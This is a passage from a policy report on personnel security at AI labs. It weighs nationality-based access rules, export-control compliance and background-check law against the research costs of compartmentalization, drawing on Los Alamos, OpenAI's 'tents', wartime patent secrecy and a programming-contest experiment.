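A rule about unverifiable histories does not mention nationality, but it would mostly affect people from a few countries. Title VII can forbid a neutral rule with that effect unless the employer shows that the job needs it. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give these cases a low priority, but employees can still sue. A rule limited to 20 custodians would be much easier to defend than one covering every job. Requiring seven years of verifiable history, as suggested for custodians, would also be easier to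 defend than listing suspect countries.

### Companies that over-applied the export rules

Several employers have faced legal trouble after misreading export rules as a reason to restrict work to citizens. In 2018 the law firm Clifford Chance agreed to pay $132,000 after it misunderstood the ITAR and limited a document-review project to US citizens. In 2019 Honda Aircraft paid $44,626 over job advertisements that required citizenship for a similar reason. Both restrictions excluded people whom the regulations treat the same as citizens.

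General Motors agreed in April 2023 to pay a $365,000 penalty over an export check that required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before starting work. The company didn't need the passport, because export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, whatever their citizenship.

In August 2023 the Justice Department brought its largest case of this kind, alleging that SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to hire them, wrongly citing export law. SpaceX denied the claim and challenged the process in court. The department dropped the case in February 2025, before a judge decided whether the company had broken the law.

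The penalties for employment discrimination are small compared with those for export violations. A person who willfully breaks export law can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. A company's lawyers therefore have a reason to err on the side of excluding people, unless someone else in the company checks the plan for discrimination.

A lab can avoid most of these mistakes by asking every new employee the same yes-or-no question after making a job offer: whether they are a US citizen, a permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum. It then needs to ask about citizenship only if the answer is no and the job involves controlled material. The lab should keep this check separate from the documents that prove a right to work, unlike General Motors, which combined the two.

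Anthropic described the June order as covering "any foreign national", a phrase that ordinarily includes green-card holders. The deemed-export rule uses "foreign person", which excludes them. This difference makes it easy to cut off permanent residents by mistake, so a lab that receives a similar letter should first ask Commerce which meaning it intends.

### Background checks by outside firms

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) requires a lab to notify a candidate, get their consent and offer them a copy of the report when an outside firm investigates their character, reputation or way of life.

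These rules protect people from secret and mistaken accusations, but they also let a suspected spy read the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can keep companies from checking for foreign influence.

ICRAA also generally bars outside firms from reporting convictions more than seven years old. Ordinary screening in California may therefore reveal almost as little about the early life of a candidate from Sacramento as about that of a candidate from Shenzhen, although someone could still get the Sacramento record by asking the court directly.

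The disclosure rules make an exception when an employer suspects wrongdoing. A lab that finds a thousand files in an employee's personal account can hire investigators without telling the employee first. The exception would not cover routine screening of applicants, because the lab has no specific reason to suspect them.

A lab's own security staff can do some of the vetting by interviewing the candidate and referees. This avoids many of the legal duties attached to outside reports, although California still requires employers to share certain public records they collect. In-house investigators also learn the lab's particular risks, but they are less likely than a specialist firm to know whether a small foreign company is a front for an intelligence service.

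Just Security proposes that Congress override ICRAA and similar state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. If Congress wanted to keep the findings of background reports secret from candidates, it would also have to change the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer to give a candidate a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it.

Labs also face legal risks if they warn each other about former employees. INSA notes that a former employer that answers a reference request honestly and in good faith usually has some protection against a defamation claim, but the protection covers facts better than suspicions. Competing labs that traded lists of suspect researchers could also face antitrust claims, because the lists might look like an agreement not to hire one another's staff. INSA suggests that a neutral third party could manage such information.

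### Federal help with vetting

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which offered AI companies help with vetting, came out a week before the June letter. It assigns this work to the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies, as part of partnerships to secure the most advanced models. Just Security suggested that the government keep its findings and give labs only a recommendation. This would avoid ICRAA's most awkward requirement, because the lab would have no outside report to hand over.

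The government may struggle to share even that much. INSA reported in 2020 that defense contractors believed agencies could not share threat information with them, even when the possible threat was one of their own employees. Those contractors had cleared staff and formal security agreements. An AI lab with neither might expect to receive less information, at least until the agencies write procedures for sharing it.

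A recommendation could also leave the lab legally exposed. Title VII's exception depends on a binding requirement, and an agency's advice may not count as one. If a researcher sued after losing access, the lab would have to defend the decision without ever having seen the reasons for it. If the agencies more often advised against researchers born in one country, the lab, not the agencies, would face the discrimination claim.

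An employee whom an agency had confused with another person of the same name could not correct the error without knowing about it. INSA advised agencies to make reasonable attempts to confirm their concerns before sharing them with an employer. A lab could also protect employees by treating a negative recommendation as a reason to change the person's duties, giving them a chance to respond, and reviewing the change after a fixed period.

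### When the lab has no choice

There is a serious argument for considering nationality even where export controls don't require a license. A government has more power over its own citizens than over others. It can refuse to renew their passports, prosecute them if they return home or pressure their relatives. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Nationality is also harder to fake than a work history, and checking it doesn't require judging anyone's character.

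A naturalized American with parents in Shanghai faces much of the same pressure through family as a Chinese citizen with parents there, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California may face less. Asking every custodian about close relatives and contacts abroad measures this risk more directly than asking about citizenship. The contacts review in ITAR section 126.18 takes a similar approach for certain transfers, so an employer need not exclude a worker for nationality alone. That provision is mainly for foreign companies that receive US defense data, so a US lab could use it as a model but could not rely on it to avoid a license requirement.

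When a lab is free to choose, role-based limits are clearly better because they treat colleagues in the same job alike, which makes them easier to defend in court. They also restrict Americans who turn malicious. But they can't replace an export license. If Commerce requires one, a Chinese engineer must stay away from the controlled material until the lab has it, even if the lab trusts her and three colleagues approve every command she runs.

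*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, concluded from the June episode that developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Establishing nationality is much easier for staff than for millions of customers. A lab can record which employees are foreign persons, limit access to that record to a few people in its export-compliance team, and prepare a setting that blocks those employees from one named model. Managers who choose people for projects should not see the record. If another letter arrives late in the afternoon, the lab could then comply the same evening without shutting out its permanent residents or anyone else the order does not cover.

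## Costs to research productivity and culture

Access limits based on a person's job avoid most of the legal trouble that comes with nationality rules, but they slow down everyone they cover, including the great majority of staff who would never steal anything. Some of these drawbacks are much easier for a lab to measure than others.

| Cost | Example | Can the lab measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A researcher can't start an experiment until someone approves access to a dataset | Yes, from the approval system's log |
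| Repeated work | Two compartments each spend a month on a technique that fails | Partly, if someone with access to both compares their records |
| Ideas never combined | One team's trick would have solved another team's problem | Hardly at all |
| Errors no outsider sees | A test of a model has a flaw, but only its authors can read the code | Only after the error causes trouble |
| Resentment between tiers | Engineers stop offering ideas to colleagues who may not answer their questions | Roughly, from staff surveys |
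| Departures | A researcher leaves for a lab where staff can read more | Roughly, from exit interviews |

A lab's approval log shows how long staff wait for access but misses most of the other losses to research. Ideas that nobody combines could easily be a larger loss than the waiting. Suppose a lab has 100 useful ideas spread evenly over ten compartments. Only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 9 percent, fall inside one compartment. Most pairs are worthless, and managers who can see several compartments will spot some of the good ones, but few researchers could notice any of the 91 percent that span two compartments.

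### Waiting for approval

If each of a lab's 500 researchers makes two access requests a week and waits four working hours for each answer, together they wait 4,000 hours a week. If they do other work in the meantime and lose only a quarter of that time, the lab loses 1,000 of its 20,000 weekly working hours (500 people at 40 hours each). This is 5 percent of its research time, or the work of 25 full-time researchers.

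The percentage doesn't depend on the size of the lab. It is the number of requests, times the wait, times the share of the wait that is lost, divided by the working week, or 2 × 4 × 0.25 ÷ 40. All these inputs are invented, and changing any of them changes the result a lot.

| Change to the example | Research time lost |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Each researcher makes five requests a week | 12.5% |
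| Researchers lose half of the waiting time | 10% |
| Answers arrive in 30 minutes, and researchers lose all of that time | 2.5% |
| Software approves nine in ten requests immediately | 0.5% |

In the fourth row, half an hour is assumed to be too short to start anything else, so cutting the wait to an eighth of its length only halves the cost.

The average approval time also doesn't show the worst delays, which occur when a researcher has to make requests one after another, as in debugging. If a program that runs beside the model weights fails five times, and each corrected version needs a four-hour approval, the researcher waits 20 working hours on what might otherwise have been an afternoon's work. A wait costs more if it leaves equipment idle. A thousand reserved chips at $2 an hour each cost $8,000 over four hours.

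Hiring more approvers would be cheap by comparison. If each request takes five minutes to read, 1,000 requests a week take 83 hours, or about two full-time people. Hiring two more to shorten the queue could save the lab many times their salaries, provided the approvers have the technical knowledge to judge the requests.

The log of access requests doesn't include requests that people decide not to make. A researcher may drop a half-formed idea rather than justify it to a stranger, and the log would show no waiting time.

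### What the experts disagreed about

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption at their first two levels of protection for research insights. Staff begin to notice the constraints at level 3, and from level 4 the measures are likely to change how the organization works. The researchers expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because insights exist in conversations and documents, so protecting them restricts more of people's daily work. Level 5 rules allow no exceptions, even when a system has failed and urgent work has stopped. Level 5 also bans staff from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is especially awkward in AI because researchers often have to combine knowledge from several areas.

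The specialists at RAND's workshop argued most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its harms mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would do some harm. They disagreed about whether the protection justified that harm for a particular organization.

Two people can agree on what access limits cost and still disagree about whether to adopt them. In another invented example, a lab has 500 researchers who cost $1 million a year each, and the limits take up 5 percent of their time, which costs $25 million a year. If losing the lab's best training method to a rival would cost $1 billion, the limits pay for themselves when they lower the yearly chance of that loss by at least 2.5 percentage points. The two people will reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the limits lower it by five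 points and the other thinks they lower it by one. Nobody has good data on the size of the reduction, so consulting more security specialists is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

The specialists also divided by profession over physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most people from intelligence agencies thought them essential for defending against a state. Each group may have been generalizing from the attackers it knew. The specialists agreed that the loss of productivity is large, but RAND did not estimate its size.

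### The colloquium at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had a similar argument in 1943. Groves had planned to make the scientists military officers. Oppenheimer was willing to accept this, but many of the people he was trying to recruit objected strongly, and Groves gave way. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer accepted tight controls on anything that might leave the laboratory in exchange for free discussion inside it.

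By June 1943 Oppenheimer had set rules that were loose by the standards of the rest of the Manhattan Project. Staff could read any document that would help them work more effectively. They could also read documents that would help them keep secrets, presumably because someone who doesn't know what is sensitive can give it away by accident. Group leaders could grant access to specific facts, and division leaders could write a recommendation to grant general access to anyone with a clearance. The library kept a list of who had seen which secret documents. Nobody regulated conversation, although Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke.

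The laboratory also held a weekly technical colloquium. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. According to the Nuclear Museum, Oppenheimer also insisted that such exchanges were essential to solving difficult problems. The two men compromised by admitting the scientific staff and excluding others, such as technicians.

Groves had practical reasons for limiting what his staff knew. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) points out that he regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. Most of the people under his command worked in factories and on construction sites, where they could do their jobs without knowing about the rest of the project. A larger share of an AI lab's staff does research and may benefit from knowing what others have found.

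The scientists at Los Alamos designed and built the bombs almost from scratch in less than three years. This is consistent with Oppenheimer's view, but there was no second laboratory without a colloquium to compare it with. The Soviet Union also received the design. The compromise favored scientists, who included the spies Fuchs and Hall. Excluding technicians may have limited what Greenglass learned, but he was the least useful of the three spies.

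The freedom inside Los Alamos also depended on vetting, because everyone who worked there needed a clearance to enter. The clearance system missed some spies, but it gave Groves some reason to tolerate open discussion among cleared staff. A modern lab that stopped vetting its staff would not have that reason, and would need many more barriers between its researchers. Vetting can therefore reduce the harm that access limits do to research, as well as the risk of theft.

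Key technical staff wore badges of one color and clerical and construction employees wore another, so the line between scientists and technicians was visible all day. This report has no record of how much resentment this caused. A lab with access tiers will create similar distinctions, which are easier to accept when they are based on a specific task rather than on rank.

### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI has used compartments that its staff call tents. In July 2025 the Financial Times, relying on several unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The work began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security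 after foreign spying threats*.

The best-known tent covered OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model codenamed Strawberry. People working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access to the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved an internet connection, and introduced biometric access controls.

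OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and has released several stronger models since, so the tents have not stopped it from making progress. The press accounts don't include any measure of the tents' drawbacks, such as approval times, duplicated experiments or resignations, so it's impossible to tell whether OpenAI would have moved faster with fewer tents. The accounts show that a leading lab tightened vetting and compartmentalization at the same time, which is the weak form of the proposal.

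The o1 case also shows that a tent can become partly obsolete. After the lab released o1, it had less reason to hide the project's existence from its own staff, though the training details could stay secret for longer.

### Secrecy and later invention

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 inventions secret, about one in every 25 applications. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies how this affected later invention. Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents directly with ordinary ones would have been misleading. The study instead relies on the date when secrecy ended. The government lifted almost all the orders on November 30, 1945, so inventors who had applied early in the war usually had to keep their secrets much longer than those who applied near the end.

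Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, using citations to measure whether others had built on an invention. Among companies and inventors without wartime research contracts from the government, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Longer secrecy apparently reduced follow-on work, and Gross describes the result as a missing generation of inventions. The gap was largest in the first few years and then faded, so the ideas were not permanently lost.

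He found no such effect among government contractors. They could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may be why their inventions kept attracting follow-on work. That would be encouraging for a lab with a good way to pass information between compartments. But contractors also had a guaranteed customer, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

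Secrecy also changed what people worked on. Companies with a high share of secret patent applications in one field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Ambitious researchers at an AI lab could similarly avoid a heavily restricted topic because they can't publish or discuss their work. If the topic is a dangerous capability, the lab would have fewer good researchers on the work where mistakes matter most.

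The secrecy policy achieved its purpose. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. These words stayed about as rare as other new words in patents and books until 1945, when their use jumped.

Wartime secrecy orders are only loosely comparable to compartments within an AI lab. The orders kept inventions from outsiders and prevented companies from selling them, while compartments keep knowledge from colleagues. Companies under secrecy orders lost expected profits, but salaried researchers in compartments still get paid. The study is better evidence that people build on what they can read than of how much a lab would lose by restricting access.

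A controlled experiment comes closer to the situation inside a lab. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran a two-week contest with 733 people on TopCoder, a programming contest platform. Participants wrote programs to analyze genetic sequences quickly and accurately, a task that came from researchers at Harvard Medical School. The organizers randomly divided people of similar skill into three groups. In the first, everyone could read each submission as soon as it was submitted. In the second, nobody could read anyone else's work until the end. The third group worked in secret for the first week and in the open for the second.

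| Result | Open throughout | Secret, then open | Secret throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted something | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Submissions | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Different approaches tried | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 100 | 83 | 71 |
| Median score | 11 | 24 | 13 |

In a programming contest, the group that could see each other's solutions produced the best program with the least work. Almost everyone who submitted in that group had read others' solutions, 34 on average, and contestants soon converged on the most promising approaches. Secrecy led more people to take part, work longer and try more approaches. Working separately wastes some effort but puts some into exploring alternatives. A lab might gain from keeping two teams apart at the start of a hard problem, when nobody knows which direction is right, and bringing them together once one approach is clearly ahead.

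Boudreau and Lakhani ran each version of the contest only once, and they warn against concluding that openness generally gives better results. They have more confidence in the tradeoff between effort and reuse. Their contestants were competing for prizes, so those in the open group had a reason to hold back work that rivals could copy. Salaried colleagues have less reason to do so, which suggests that openness would discourage effort less inside a company than it did in the contest, and that compartments would bring a smaller gain in effort in return for the lost sharing.

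### Safety problems that fewer people can see

Secrecy can hide a danger from the people who would recognize it. The physicist Richard Feynman described such a case from the Manhattan Project in a lecture some thirty years later. Staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, did not know what the material was for. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and made sure never to have that much in one place, but they did not know that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction with far less. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, saw how workers were handling the solutions and realized the danger. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain it, and the engineers changed the plant. He recalled having to press the army to let him tell the engineers how the process worked.

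A team at an AI lab might build a model with a dangerous ability and test it badly, while the colleague who would have noticed the flaw works in another compartment. The risk is greatest for techniques that give a model a specific dangerous capability. Labs have strong reasons to restrict access to that work most tightly, so the fewest people would see it.

If each reader independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 92 percent with 50 readers and 23 percent with five. The real loss from restricting access may be smaller, because people don't always read the files they can open, as the decline in code review shows. A lab can also make up for much of the loss by assigning reviewers. Two reviewers who each have a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw, independently of each other, would together find it 84 percent of the time.

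Secrecy rules can also make employees afraid to report a problem they have already noticed, because they may not know whether describing it to someone outside the compartment would break a confidentiality agreement. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned of a similar effect. A company could also use the rules as a pretext to punish a critic, and outsiders would struggle to check this because the evidence is secret.

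The usual reply is that a lab can restrict access to files and still let staff report problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection at their second level, before a lab sets up formal compartments. Groves enforced strict compartments, but he later testified that he had told everyone on the Manhattan Project to telephone him directly if they thought something would delay the bomb by as much as a day.

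A lab could name a few people who are allowed to hear safety concerns from any compartment. Each compartment's confidentiality agreement should state that staff may report to them. These people should be independent of the managers who run the research, and they should tell whoever reported a problem what happened next, even if they have to leave out details. US trade-secret law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but many safety concerns don't involve a broken law.

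Open reporting would not have helped at Oak Ridge, because nobody there knew enough to report anything. The plant needed a visit from an expert who understood the danger. A lab should therefore also send safety specialists into each compartment on a regular schedule. These specialists would learn a lot about the lab's research, so the lab would have to vet them as carefully as its custodians and give each one access to only one or two compartments at a time.

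### Comparison with clearance delays and exclusion

Part of the argument for replacing vetting with access limits is that the limits burden a lab less than refusing to hire people it can't check. That depends on how well the lab runs the limits. The next table uses invented figures to compare how much research time the same 500-person lab would lose each year under several policies.

| Policy | Assumption | Researcher-years lost each year |
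|---|---|---|
| Access limits with slow approvals | Everyone loses 5% of their time | 25 |
| Access limits with fast approvals | Everyone loses 0.5% of their time | 2.5 |
| Clearance before full access | 75 new hires work at half speed for six months | 19 |
| Refusing one candidate in ten | 50 jobs go to people who are 20% less productive | 10 |
| Refusing one candidate in ten | 50 jobs stay empty | 50 |

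Badly run access limits could lose more research time than excluding people would, but fast ones would lose much less than any of the alternatives. A new researcher who works at half speed for six months while waiting for a clearance loses 520 hours, the same amount that someone losing two hours a week to slow approvals would lose in five years.

The table leaves out some large costs of both approaches. For access limits, it omits the value lost when compartments keep ideas apart. For vetting, it omits the harm to honest people whom the lab turns away, the legal risk of rejecting them, and the benefit to rivals that hire them. The lab also can't choose just one row, because it needs some access limits even if it vets its staff. It must decide how strict to make those limits after vetting, so the extra cost of each added restriction matters more than the total.

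Strict limits can also drive people away, which creates a security risk. If the share of researchers who leave each year rose from 10 to 12 percent, a lab with 500 researchers would lose ten more people annually. Each would take their knowledge with them, and some could bring a competitor secrets the limits were meant to protect. This risk should shrink if rival labs adopt similar rules, because fewer labs would offer researchers more freedom.

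### Ways to lower the cost

Writing a good summary for another team takes time, so a lab should reuse the summaries it has. Someone can write a summary without the sensitive details, and an internal library can offer it to every employee with the right access, as the Los Alamos library did with documents. Summaries of failures may be the most useful. A note that a technique gave no benefit on large models would save another team a month and reveal much less than a working recipe. Rivals would also benefit from knowing which ideas fail, so the notes still need some protection.

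Tools that run jobs without exposing files can remove the need for many access requests. A researcher who wants to know how a secret training method performs on a new mix of data could submit the data and get back a score without seeing the method. Nobody would have to approve each run, although the lab should limit the number of runs, because many scores together can reveal details of the method, just as many summaries can.

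A lab can set a time limit, such as one hour, for requests that still need a person's approval. If nobody decides in time, the system should send the request to another approver. It should never approve the request automatically, because an insider could then get access just by waiting. Team leaders can approve access to the material they know best, as group leaders did at Los Alamos, while security staff concentrate on unusual requests. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend temporary access for privileged accounts, which a lab can usually grant more quickly than permanent access.

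Compartments should also expire. In wartime, any one of four government agencies could have a patent secrecy order placed on an invention, but lifting it early required all four to agree and took two to six months. Officials noticed a tendency to play it safe and leave orders in place. A lab will have the same problem if any manager can create a compartment and nobody is responsible for closing it. In 1951 Congress limited each order to one year unless an agency renewed it, and gave inventors a way to appeal.

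A lab that creates ten compartments a year would have 50 after five years if none expired. If each compartment instead ended after a year unless someone made a case for renewing it, and the lab renewed 30 percent of them each time, it would have about 14. When a compartment ends, the lab can open its files to most researchers, who can then combine old ideas with new ones.

Some secrets shouldn't expire on a schedule. At the end of 1945, fewer than 800 patent secrecy orders remained in force, most of them on nuclear energy. A lab could likewise keep restricting techniques that would help someone build a weapon, while releasing ordinary efficiency tricks once rivals have caught up.

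No AI lab has published figures on how much compartments harm its research productivity or culture. A lab could measure this by introducing a new rule in a random half of its teams, and in the other half three months later. It could then compare how many experiments each half finished and how many people asked to transfer. Teams that depend on each other would have to change together, or delays in one half would slow the other. Anthropic took a step in this direction with its 2026 trial of extreme security.
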